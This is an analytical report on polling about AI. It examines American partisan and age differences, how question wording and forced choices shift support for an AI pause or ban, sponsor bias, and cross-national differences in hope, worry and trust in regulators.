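The size of the partisan gap over whether AI development is moving too fast depends on the poll. YouGov found 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans saying "too fast" in early May, and 71 and 66 percent three weeks later. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76 and 54 percent. Between June and September, company leaders called for a slowdown and Trump came out against one, so some Republicans may have followed him. But YouGov uses an opt-in panel and AP-NORC a probability sample, which could also explain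 the difference. Only repeating the same question could show whether Republicans changed their views.

The parties also differ in how concerned they are about AI. A Quinnipiac poll found that 89 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned, but 49 percent of Democrats were very concerned, compared with 28 percent of Republicans.

### Age and use of AI

Polls differ on whether younger or older people worry more about AI. In YouGov's early May poll, 64 percent of adults under 30 said AI was moving too fast, compared with 79 percent of those aged 65 and over. AP-NORC, however, found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). YouGov found that half of adults under 30 and 62 percent of older people opposed local data centres, whereas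 Annenberg found opposition among 70 percent of those under 30 and 57 percent of those 65 and over.

Polls also differ on whether younger or older people are more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs. A YouGov survey for CBS News (2026) in May found younger people somewhat less likely than older people to expect this. Quinnipiac found them the most likely, with 81 percent of Generation Z (born from 1997) expecting it, compared with 66 percent of baby boomers (born between 1946 and 1964).

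In all three comparisons, young people are less worried than older people on YouGov's opt-in panel but more worried in the probability samples. Pew's earlier test of opt-in panels found the largest errors among adults under 30, so the probability samples are probably closer to the truth. But the type of sample may not explain the whole difference. Eom and colleagues used a commercial online panel and still found that the youngest adults were the most likely to see AI as a serious risk to society. YouGov's young respondents also worried more than average about jobs that they or their families depend on.

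People who use AI often are more hopeful about it. In the summer Annenberg survey, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country. Among those who had used it many times or almost daily, 29 percent expected harm and 29 percent expected benefit. Use may make people more favourable, or people who dislike AI may avoid it, but these figures are not enough to tell which.

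Most heavy users of AI still want more regulation. Sixty-three percent of them said the government had done too little, compared with 71 percent of non-users, a difference that could be due to chance. Heavy users were also about as likely as everyone else to oppose a data centre nearby. Familiarity with AI does not always reduce concern. Quinnipiac found that half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything.

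Between the two Quinnipiac polls, the share of Americans who had used AI to research something rose from 37 to 51 percent, and the share who expected harm from it also rose. The spread of AI alone is therefore unlikely to remove the demand for regulation.

### Whom Americans trust with AI

In the AP-NORC poll, 31 percent of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67 percent disapproved. But only 23 percent trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, while 21 percent trusted the Republican Party more and 39 percent trusted neither. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half thought their own was better equipped to handle it.

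Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published on 22 September, two days before AP-NORC began its interviews, reports a significant advantage for the Democrats. Rasmussen polled voters, while AP-NORC polled all adults. AP-NORC also let people answer "neither", and the four in ten who did may include some with a mild preference. Together, the polls are consistent with a small Democratic lead, but not with strong public confidence in the Democrats.

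Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have. This 65-point partisan gap was the narrowest of the eight, but it is much wider than the gaps in opinions about AI itself.

Pew found that 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, and 59 percent had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly, according to University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*. Most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought the administration and Congress were taking the risks of AI too lightly, and wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

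Many people evidently want rules from a government they do not expect to regulate well. They may think that the government should act but doubt that the present one will. Democrats were both keener on regulation and more sceptical of the government's ability to provide it, which suggests that many had the Trump administration in mind. Distrust still makes any particular limit harder to agree on, because somebody has to enforce it. In the first Annenberg survey, 52 percent wanted the federal government to lead on regulation and 15 percent the states, while a third were not sure.

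### After the midterms

Concern about AI decided few votes in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. In a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, 1 percent of respondents said AI had driven their vote, the lowest share for any issue listed (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when asked which industries the Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. On election day, the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests.

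Voters choosing a member of Congress have a single vote to cover every issue, and inflation or a war can easily outweigh AI even for someone who badly wants it regulated. A politician who ignores the majority who want slower AI development may therefore lose very few votes over it, at least until more people lose their jobs to AI or it causes a disaster that voters notice. In a local ballot on a data centre, by contrast, people vote on that issue alone.

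## How much do the answers depend on the question asked?

Polls on limiting AI can seem to contradict one another. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that in summer 2025, 67 percent of American adults favoured a temporary pause on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, and 16 percent opposed it. That autumn, in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 percent said companies should either never develop superhuman AI or wait until it is provably safe and controllable. Yet the 1,007 likely voters polled in June 2026 for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful AI by 66 to 21 percent, and to no regulation by 78 to 8.

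One could conclude from these polls that two thirds of Americans want to halt the most advanced AI, or that only a fifth do.

### What people accept and what they prefer

Verasight, a polling company, asked about a single proposal, a pause, so people who found it acceptable could say yes even if they preferred something else. The AI Policy Institute used forced-choice questions, which make respondents pick one of two or more competing policies, so someone who would accept more than one has to show which they prefer.

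A hypothetical electorate of 100 voters is considering three policies: a pause on more powerful AI, compulsory safety standards without a pause, and no new rules.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice | Would they accept a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Pause | Standards | No new rules | Yes |
| 45 | Standards | Pause | No new rules | Yes |
| 15 | Standards | No new rules | Pause | No |
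| 10 | No new rules | Standards | Pause | No |
| 10 | No opinion | – | – | Not sure |

If a pollster asks these voters whether they support a pause, 65 say yes and 25 say no. If they have to choose between standards and a pause, they prefer standards by 70 to 20. They also prefer standards to no new rules by 80 to 10, and a pause to no new rules by 65 to 25. Their views don't change between questions, but the 45 who rank standards first and would accept a pause count as supporters of a pause in the first question and opponents in the second.

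The real electorate seems to contain many such people. When the AI Policy Institute offered only a ban or no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. The ban would last only until research proved the more powerful systems safe, so it was really a pause. Support for it was three times as high as when standards were also an option.

The Future of Life Institute's poll supports the same conclusion. Its 2,000 respondents rated several approaches separately, according to pollster Bryson Gillette's full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Seventy-three percent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 percent supported an immediate pause. Those shares add up to 137 percent, so at least 37 percent must have supported both.

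The wording of the options also explains part of the puzzle. Verasight described a pause that would last until stronger regulations were in place, so people whose first choice is regulation could easily support it. The forced choice made respondents choose between the two. Its standards option also described guardrails that would stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control. Respondents who believed these guardrails would work had little reason to want a ban as well. People who doubt that any guardrail would work might choose differently, so the 66 percent partly reflects a belief about what standards can achieve.

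In the same June poll, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. That is nearly four times the share who chose a pause in the forced-choice question, but it does not necessarily show greater support for a pause. Respondents who chose standards instead could also agree with this statement if they expected the standards to enforce that condition.

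The surveys also differ in date, sample and the AI systems they described. These differences could explain some of the gap between 67 and 21 percent, but not why a ban got much more support against one alternative than against another in a single poll.

### The alternatives on offer

The clearest example is an AI Policy Institute poll that compared an identically worded ban on local data centres with two different alternatives. Respondents preferred the ban by 57 to 21 percent when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules. They preferred the alternative by 47 to 38 percent when it required the data centres' AI systems to meet safety, security and transparency rules and included job protections such as retraining. Support for the ban fell by 19 points between the two versions, well above the margin of error for the difference, which would be about eight points even if each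 version went to only half of the sample.

Offering more answers can reduce support for the strictest one. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 30 percent said that superhuman AI should never be developed, while about a third would allow it once it was safe. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that when the same pollster asked 1,000 registered voters a year later whether they opposed companies building superintelligent AI, 58 percent said yes. Some of them probably meant "not yet". Leaving out a middle answer has a similar effect on questions about pace. The AI Policy Institute's website reports 82 percent for slowing AI down and 8 percent for speeding it up. Ortutay and Sanders reported that when AP-NORC let people call the present pace about right, 64 percent said "too fast".

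In November 2025, two organisations published apparently opposite results on who should regulate AI. TechNet, a network of technology executives, announced that 75 percent of voters wanted "a single national AI development policy". In the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* that month, only 19 percent wanted Congress to block states from regulating AI, and 57 percent opposed it. That question also said Congress would add the measure to a military spending bill, and some people may have disliked that regardless of their views on AI regulation.

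When the AI Policy Institute polled voters in June 2026, half wanted states to act on AI until Congress passes a single national policy. Another 20 percent would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 16 percent would bar them from regulating AI. Neither of the November polls included the most popular of these options.

### Preambles

Pollsters often introduce an unfamiliar topic with a sentence or two of background. Respondents can infer from this which answer sensible people give. Verasight, for example, began by saying that "some experts" had proposed a pause, but mentioned no experts who opposed one.

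YouGov (2023) ran an early test of question wording in its polls on the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. In the first poll, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Sixty-nine percent supported a pause. YouGov then ran a second poll with three versions of the question. Support was 58 percent without background, 61 percent with the supporters' view and 60 percent with both sides, so the background made almost no difference.

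Later that month, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, asked 2,444 adults a more neutral version of the question. It told them that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and gave the view of others who disagreed. Respondents could also say they were neutral.

| Question in April 2023 | Support | Oppose | Neutral or not sure | Support among those who took a side |
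|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll, supporters' view only | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| YouGov, second poll, both sides | 60% | 21% | 19% | 74% |
| Rethink Priorities, both sides, neutral option | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |

The neutral option may have drawn some people away from "support", but support was lower than in YouGov's polls even among those who took a side. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain this, but it also used a different panel, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of wording. The eight-point drop between YouGov's two polls when the question gave only the supporters' view shows that results can shift for reasons other than the text of the question. In every version, though, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one.

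How a survey describes AI may matter more. Early in 2023, Monmouth University told respondents that AI meant computers that can think for themselves, and 9 percent expected it to do more good than harm. In April, 48 percent of Rethink Priorities' respondents expected the same. Rethink Priorities also offered finer gradations of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way didn't have to answer "equal". Its researchers could not say which difference explained the gap, but they suspected that Monmouth's phrase made people picture something hostile.

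The Future of Life Institute's respondents read the longest introduction. Before giving their views on policy, they saw a list of what superhuman AI might do, including outmanoeuvring human organisations, and rated reasons for and against developing it. Although the text mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", the survey recorded the views of people who had just spent several minutes thinking about superhuman AI, which most Americans have not done.

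### Yes-saying and missing "don't know" options

Survey researchers call the habit of saying yes to everything acquiescence. Pollsters can detect it by asking for agreement with opposite statements.

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), run by the Sentience Institute, did this in 2023 with 1,099 American adults. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, describe two separate scales, each the average of three items rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

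- The slowdown scale covered support for public campaigns to slow AI, support for government regulation that slows it, and opposition to such regulation, with the last item reversed.
- The ban scale covered bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI.

If respondents answered consistently, their ratings for supporting and opposing the same regulation would add up to 8. The averages were 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.30. A tendency to agree with any statement may have raised each average by about 0.15 points, though some people may have misread the negative statement. The ban scale had no reversed item to correct for this, but its average of 4.71 would still be above the midpoint of 4 after subtracting 0.15.

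Support for a slowdown averaged 4.79, almost the same as for a ban. Bullock and colleagues avoided making respondents choose between the two policies because they wanted to capture mixed preferences. Most respondents apparently drew little distinction between them, as the two scales had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. The best predictor of support for both was how dangerous people thought AI was, so agreeing with a ban may have been a way for many respondents to express alarm about AI in general. The Sentience Institute ran the survey again in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*), but these results on regulation date from 2023.

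People also agree with statements that campaigners treat as opposed. In a 2025 survey of about 5,600 adults, Rethink Priorities found that those who thought AI posed severe dangers were also more likely to say that present-day ethical problems deserved attention over speculative harms. A tendency to agree with any statement probably doesn't explain this alone, because the same people were less likely to agree that AI development should accelerate. Most seem to have been worried about both kinds of harm. When the researchers asked about the ethical problems without mentioning speculative harms, average agreement rose from 1.0 to 1.4 on a scale from −3 to +3.

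When a question has no "don't know" option, some people who are uncertain appear to hold an opinion. One question in TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult carried out, offered two options for AI policy and no "don't know". Seventy-one percent chose a single national policy, and 29 percent chose "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". On related questions in the same poll that did offer "don't know", between 11 and 22 percent chose it. If 18 percent had chosen it here, and support for both options had fallen proportionally, the result would have been 58 percent to 24 percent.

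The respondents then answered a dozen more questions, nearly all built around arguments for national rules, such as the burden of 50 sets of laws on small companies. Afterwards, the pollsters repeated the original question, adding the words "after learning more". Support for a national policy had risen by only four points, to 75 percent, the figure that TechNet's *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025) used for its headline. Most of the majority therefore had causes other than these arguments, probably including the choice of answers offered.

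### Choosing between whole proposals

Researchers can reduce some of these problems by varying several parts of a policy at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did this in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and China. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents repeatedly choose between two invented proposals. Each proposal had three features:

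- Its objective was either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation.
- Either governments or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply either nationally or internationally.

Each person compared nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. For every feature, the researchers calculated a marginal mean:

marginal mean = proposals with the feature that respondents chose / all proposals with the feature.

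If a feature made no difference, proposals with it would be chosen 50 percent of the time (its marginal mean). Proposals for safety were chosen about 56 percent of the time and proposals for innovation about 44 percent, a gap of 12 points. This gap understates the preference, because both proposals had the same objective in about 43 percent of pairs. In the other pairs, people must have chosen safety roughly 60 percent of the time. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were much weaker, about three points each, and varied more between countries.

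Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and even the less popular features had average ratings above the midpoint of 4. So respondents preferred rules for safety but would on average also accept rules that promote innovation.

Some people answered the experiment's questions casually. Respondents chose the first proposal in 55.8 percent of pairs, whatever it contained. This can't explain the preference for safety, because the researchers randomised the features, but the advantage of coming first was about half as large as that of safety in pairs whose objectives differed. Thirty-nine percent also failed an attention check whose text told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. But the check was quite demanding, and Lundgren and Tallberg found nearly the same preferences among those who passed.

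The order of the topics barely affected the preference for safety, but the preference for governments over firms was three to four points stronger in the second and third topics than in the first. That difference is as large as the average preference. People seem to have already had a view on safety, but to have formed their view on who should write the rules as they worked through the topics.

### How firm the opinions are

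Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that questions about AI policy may produce "pseudo-opinions", answers that people form on the spot and might not give again. Most respondents at the time had probably never considered a pause in AI development before the pollster asked about one. Seventy-two percent said that in daily life they worried little or not at all about the effects of AI. Rethink Priorities reported that this share had fallen to 56 percent by 2025, but the most common answer was still "only a little bit".

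Few voters rank AI among their main concerns. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues. People can hold a firm opinion on an issue they rarely think about, but they are less likely to have considered the details of a policy.

The general wish for regulation seems firmer than opinions on particular rules, and it can persist after people hear a counterargument, at least within a single survey. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five of the domestic proposals before Congress that the researchers presented. Deliberative polls are a stronger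 test because they add discussion.

### Pollsters with a cause

Several of these polls come from organisations that want a particular result. The Future of Life Institute organised both the 2023 letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute describes itself as an independent research organisation, but its founder runs a separate group that lobbies on AI. In an appeal for donations, the institute called its polling "instrumental" in getting policymakers to take the risks seriously. TechNet represents technology companies, and the Institute for Family Studies campaigns against blocking state AI laws. The September poll that ranked AI last was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whose run for Congress the AI industry had opposed.

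Sponsors can choose questions that suit them and headlines that exaggerate the answers. The Future of Life Institute called its 64 percent a "strong consensus", though more than a third of respondents chose neither of the two answers it had combined. But the sponsors also publish much of what a reader needs to check their claims. The AI Policy Institute releases the full wording of its questions, along with the results for each group. TechNet published its whole questionnaire in order, so readers can see the arguments that came before the question that produced the 75 percent.

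The AI Policy Institute also paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions in 2023, and the results were close. This is good evidence that the institute's survey volunteers were not unusual compared with YouGov's. Because YouGov used the same wording, the repeat did not test whether the questions were fair.

Polls find majority support for AI safety rules whether or not a campaigning group sponsors them. Quinnipiac University found 86 percent support for independent safety standards for AI companies in September 2026, and a Fox News poll that May found that most voters would put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. Support for a pause doesn't depend on a campaigning sponsor either, since Verasight paid for its own survey and found slightly more support than the Future of Life Institute did. There is much less evidence on whether people prefer standards to a pause or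 ban, and it comes mainly from the AI Policy Institute. The Future of Life Institute's poll gives some support for ranking standards higher, because its respondents were more likely to support slow, heavily regulated development than an immediate pause, even though the institute campaigns for a prohibition.

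## Do people in different countries want the same thing?

In nearly every country surveyed, most people want AI regulated. Countries differ much more in how hopeful their people are about AI and in which governments those people trust to write the rules. A hopeful public may still want strict rules. Indians, for example, are far more excited about AI than Germans, yet in one survey they were also more likely to choose regulation over innovation.

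### Hope and worry

Ipsos, a market research company, has run its AI Monitor survey every year since 2022. In spring 2025 it questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries. On average, 59 percent agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 percent a year earlier, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the institute's annual AI Index. Fifty-two percent said these products made them nervous. The two shares add up to 111 percent, so at least 11 percent must have agreed with both statements.

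People in China and Southeast Asia were the most hopeful about AI. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80 percent expected it to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half were nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. Since 2022, the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI has risen by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, but it has also risen by 9 in China, so the gap between China and these two countries has hardly narrowed.

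Nervousness rose most in India, by 14 points in a year, while excitement there rose by 2. The regional pattern was much the same a year later. Ipsos' 32-country *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that people in Asia and Latin America are more likely to see benefits, and people in Europe and North America are more likely to feel nervous.

Pew Research Center found less enthusiasm in surveys of 25 countries in the first half of 2025, reported in *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). The surveys had 28,333 respondents outside the United States and two American samples of 3,605 and 5,023. A median of 34 percent felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16 percent felt more excited, and 42 percent felt both equally. Each median is the figure for the middle country, so every country counts equally regardless of population.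 Half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. No more than three in ten people in any country were mainly excited.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran a larger survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, report that 57 percent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39 percent in advanced economies. Half of people in emerging economies said the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. In advanced economies, 38 percent said they do and 37 percent said they don't.

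### Regulation and innovation

People in rich and poor countries agree more about regulation. Seventy percent of people in the Melbourne and KPMG survey, including a majority in almost every country, thought AI needed regulating. Only 43 percent thought their country's existing laws were sufficient. A clear majority in each of the 47 countries supported international rules. This agreement spans many countries, but 70 percent is well short of consensus.

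It also leaves open who should regulate AI. Respondents could choose more than one arrangement, and in almost every country a majority backed each one offered, including national laws, an independent regulator, joint regulation by government and industry, and self-regulation by industry.

In a survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) asked people to choose between advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation and protecting affected industries through regulation. It interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries between 22 September and 10 October 2025. On average, 58 percent chose innovation and 41 percent chose protection. The table shows the answers in ten countries alongside the share of people there who were wholly or mostly excited about AI.

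| Country | Advance science and medicine | Protect industries through regulation | Wholly or mostly excited about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 71% | 29% | 80% |
| South Korea | 70% | 30% | 65% |
| Poland | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Japan | 67% | 33% | 44% |
| Germany | 63% | 37% | 47% |
| United Kingdom | 54% | 46% | 45% |
| United States | 53% | 44% | 33% |
| Singapore | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| South Africa | 47% | 53% | 65% |
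| India | 46% | 54% | 69% |

Across the 19 countries for which Stanford HAI charts the answers, excitement about AI is only weakly correlated with choosing innovation (about 0.2). Ipsos gives each national sample outside the United States a credibility interval of 5.3 points, so the results in India, South Africa and seven other countries are too close to call. But the 21-point difference between India and Poland is too large to be explained by that interval.

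The question is lopsided. One option promises progress in medicine and the other protects industries, and neither mentions safety. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in seven countries to choose between rules for safety and rules for innovation, respondents preferred the safety rules. The two results are compatible, because people can value innovation above the protection of industries and safety above innovation.

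### Whom people trust to regulate

People's trust in their own government to regulate AI responsibly varies widely between countries. In the 2025 AI Monitor, 81 percent of Singaporeans and 76 percent of Indonesians had this trust, compared with an average of 54 percent. The United States had the lowest share, at 31 percent.

Pew Research Center found more trust among Americans than Ipsos did, with 44 percent trusting the United States to regulate AI effectively. People in five countries trusted their own country less, with Greece lowest at 22 percent. Pew asked about trust in the country, while Ipsos asked about the government, and some Americans who distrust the people in office may have more faith in the country. A country's rank also depends on which others were surveyed, and Ipsos's AI Monitor did not include Greece.

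Pew also asked about trust in the European Union, the United States and China. The last column of this table is a count from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025), which gives the figures for every country.

| Regulator | Median share who trust it | Countries, of 25, where more than half trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 16 |
| European Union | 53% | 13 |
| United States | 37% | 7 |
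| China | 27% | 4 |

Trust varied widely between countries, which the medians don't show. In Nigeria, 79 percent trusted the United States and the same share trusted China, but only 46 percent trusted their own country. In Japan, 41 percent trusted the United States and 7 percent trusted China. In Indonesia and South Africa, more people trusted China than the United States.

Poushter and colleagues found that people tend to trust a foreign power on AI if they like it in general, so the figures from early 2025 may already be out of date. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later survey in three dozen countries, in which more people also had confidence in Xi Jinping than in Donald Trump. Trust in the US on AI has probably fallen too, though the survey's figures concern the countries and their leaders in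 general.

Majorities everywhere support international rules on AI, but the two countries that build nearly all frontier AI are the least trusted to regulate it. This complicates any worldwide limit, because an agreement between those two countries would need inspectors that people in other countries have reason to trust.

### A limit on military AI

One international study tested opinion on a specific limit. In January 2026, Ipsos interviewed 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries (Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch report the results in *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). They preregistered the study, meaning they filed their plan before collecting data, so they could not quietly adjust their predictions to fit the answers.

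Respondents judged six military uses of AI, three involving lethal force and three not. Within each set, the AI advised a person, acted with a person involved in the decision, or acted entirely on its own. Support was higher for the non-lethal uses and fell as the AI became more independent. In all nine countries, people gave the least support to AI that uses lethal force on its own.

Agreement among Americans, Chinese and Taiwanese on any question about weapons is notable, but here they agree only on an order of preference. A use can come last in every country and still have many supporters, and people who dislike such weapons may want their own army to have them if a rival does. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that the public accepts many military uses of AI and is uneasy mainly about this one.

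They also tested why people support military AI. The strongest predictor was a belief that AI in general is beneficial, followed by a hawkish view of foreign policy. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions predicted lower support mainly for fully autonomous lethal force. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw more risk in AI supported its military use more, perhaps because they thought their country needed it. If so, growing fear of AI may not increase support for limiting it, and could strengthen the argument for an arms race.

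### Who answers online surveys

Comparisons between countries are less reliable than comparisons within one, partly because the samples differ. In countries where many people are offline, online samples consist largely of younger, urban and educated people. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents in the Melbourne and KPMG survey were disproportionately urban and well educated.

Pew interviewed people by telephone in most of the richer countries and face to face in ten others, including India, Nigeria and Brazil, so it reached people whom online surveys miss. In its Indian sample, 35 percent had heard nothing about AI and another 19 percent gave no answer. In the online survey for Google, only 6 percent of Indians said they knew nothing about AI tools.

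It is possible to check roughly how much this matters, although the two questions differ. Pew let people say that they were equally excited and concerned, and Ipsos made them lean one way. Suppose that everyone who told Pew "equally" would have leaned towards excitement if pressed. Leaving out people who gave no answer, the highest share that Pew could then have found is

(more excited + equally) / (more excited + equally + more concerned).

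| Country | Pew: more excited | Pew: equally | Pew: more concerned | Highest possible share excited | Ipsos: share excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20% | 36% | 24% | 70% | 80% |
| Brazil | 10% | 37% | 48% | 49% | 61% |
| Mexico | 13% | 47% | 35% | 63% | 69% |
| India | 16% | 39% | 19% | 74% | 69% |
| South Korea | 22% | 61% | 16% | 84% | 65% |
| United States | 10% | 38% | 50% | 49% | 33% |

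In Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico, the online sample was more excited than would be consistent with Pew's results, even under this generous assumption. Differences in wording or the months between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but its direction is what we would expect if online samples exaggerate enthusiasm in poorer countries. The discrepancy is most serious for Brazil, which is among the hopeful countries in Ipsos's figures but about as worried as the United States in Pew's.

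Gillespie and colleagues found that the contrast between emerging and advanced economies remained after they controlled for age and education. This strengthens the finding but does not rule out sampling bias, because people who fill in online surveys may be keener on technology than people of the same age and education who don't.

### Agreeing, translating and speaking freely

People in some countries are more likely than people in others to agree with almost any statement. According to Stanford HAI, respondents in Japan were among the least likely to agree with nearly every statement about AI in the AI Monitor, favourable or not. A low figure for excitement in Japan is therefore weak evidence of pessimism about AI.

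One remedy is to compare answers about a good outcome with answers about a bad one. In the survey for Google, Ipsos asked how likely it was that AI would create such abundance by 2050 that humans could live off its benefits, and how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. The table shows the share who called each outcome very or extremely likely.

| Country | Abundance | Destruction of humanity | Difference in points |
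|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 58% | 23% | +35 |
| South Korea | 35% | 14% | +21 |
| India | 52% | 46% | +6 |
| South Africa | 44% | 38% | +6 |
| Germany | 15% | 12% | +3 |
| United States | 12% | 18% | −6 |

In the first column, Indians are 40 points more hopeful than Americans. Subtracting the second column reduces the gap to 12 points and puts Indians close to Germans. Nigerians and South Koreans are still far more hopeful than Americans. The subtraction may overcorrect, because someone can sincerely think that AI will either save the world or ruin it. But nearly half of online respondents in India think AI will probably destroy humanity by 2050, so it would be wrong to describe the country as unworried.

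Translation also makes it harder to compare countries. Ipsos asked whether AI made people "nervous", Pew whether they were "concerned", and the Melbourne researchers whether they were worried. These words differ in strength even in English, and their nearest equivalents in Hindi or Korean may differ more. The United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) needed 36 languages to cover 21 countries, which represent 63 percent of the world's population. Each translation may shift the answers by a few points, and readers can't tell the direction from the percentages. Translation is less likely to explain a change within one country, such as India's 14-point rise in nervousness, though a change in who took part still could.

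Censorship mostly affects what people say about their own government, but it may also affect what people in China say about AI. Respondents may doubt that an online survey is anonymous and see little to gain from criticising a technology that the state promotes. Even sincere answers are shaped by a debate in which the authorities decide how much criticism people hear. Pew's survey of 25 countries did not include China, so it can't be used to check the Chinese results. The evidence that Chinese people are enthusiastic about AI is therefore weaker than the evidence that Americans are worried about it, though the enthusiasm may be real.

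### Why some countries are more hopeful

Even allowing for all this, South Koreans do seem less worried about AI than Americans, since Pew found the same difference using random samples in both countries. Researchers have offered several explanations for such differences.

Economic growth is one possible explanation for why people in some countries are more hopeful about AI than people in others. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* links excitement about AI to people's economic outlook. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI offers relatively more to people in emerging economies, who may see it as a way to become prosperous faster. Nigeria fits this explanation well, but people in Singapore and South Korea are also more hopeful than most Europeans, even though both countries are already rich.

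Experience of using AI might also matter. Four in five people in emerging economies told the Melbourne researchers that they used it regularly, compared with 58 percent in advanced economies. Within the United States, frequent users are more hopeful too. Japan is a clear exception. In the survey for Google, 46 percent of Japanese respondents had used an AI tool in the past year, compared with 54 percent of Americans, yet 69 percent of Japanese respondents expected AI in the workplace to create jobs and help workers, compared with 29 percent of Americans. Japan's shortage of workers may be part of the reason.

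Trust in the state is a somewhat better supported explanation. Across Pew's 25 countries, concern about AI tends to be lower where more people trust their own country to regulate it. The correlation between the share who trust their country to do this and the share who are mainly concerned about AI is about −0.5, so trust would account for about a quarter of the variation in concern between countries. Australia is an exception, since 65 percent trust their country to regulate AI and 49 percent are mainly concerned. Attitudes to AI may also influence trust. Within countries, people who are enthusiastic about AI are more likely to trust their country to regulate it, perhaps because they see less for a regulator to get wrong.

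None of these explanations covers every country, and they overlap. Singapore, for example, has had decades of growth, uses AI heavily and has a trusted government, so its people's hopefulness could come from any of the three.

### Pauses and bans

Researchers have asked people in dozens of countries how they feel about AI, but hardly ever whether its development should stop. Pew Research Center published questions on how much people had heard about AI, how they felt about it and whom they trusted to regulate it, but none on a pause or a ban. Gillespie and colleagues report views on regulation in general. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents chose between kinds of rules, none of which would have halted AI development.

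The survey for Google asked whether limits on AI are making the respondent's country miss out on the technology's economic benefits. On average, 36 percent chose that statement, and 63 percent chose the alternative, that the economy can benefit from AI. South Africans were the most likely to choose the first statement, at 49 percent, although a slight majority of them had preferred regulation to innovation. The two statements don't exclude each other, and neither concerns the limits people want, though the survey has no closer question.

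There is almost no evidence on whether majorities in other countries support a pause, as they do in the United States. Levels of worry are not a reliable guide. Indians are more hopeful than Americans but also much more likely to expect a catastrophe, and either belief could determine whether they support a pause. The lack of evidence matters most for China, because Trump's main objection to a slowdown is that China would not join it, and no large published survey has asked the Chinese public whether their country should join one.

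## Do AI experts agree with one another, and with the public?

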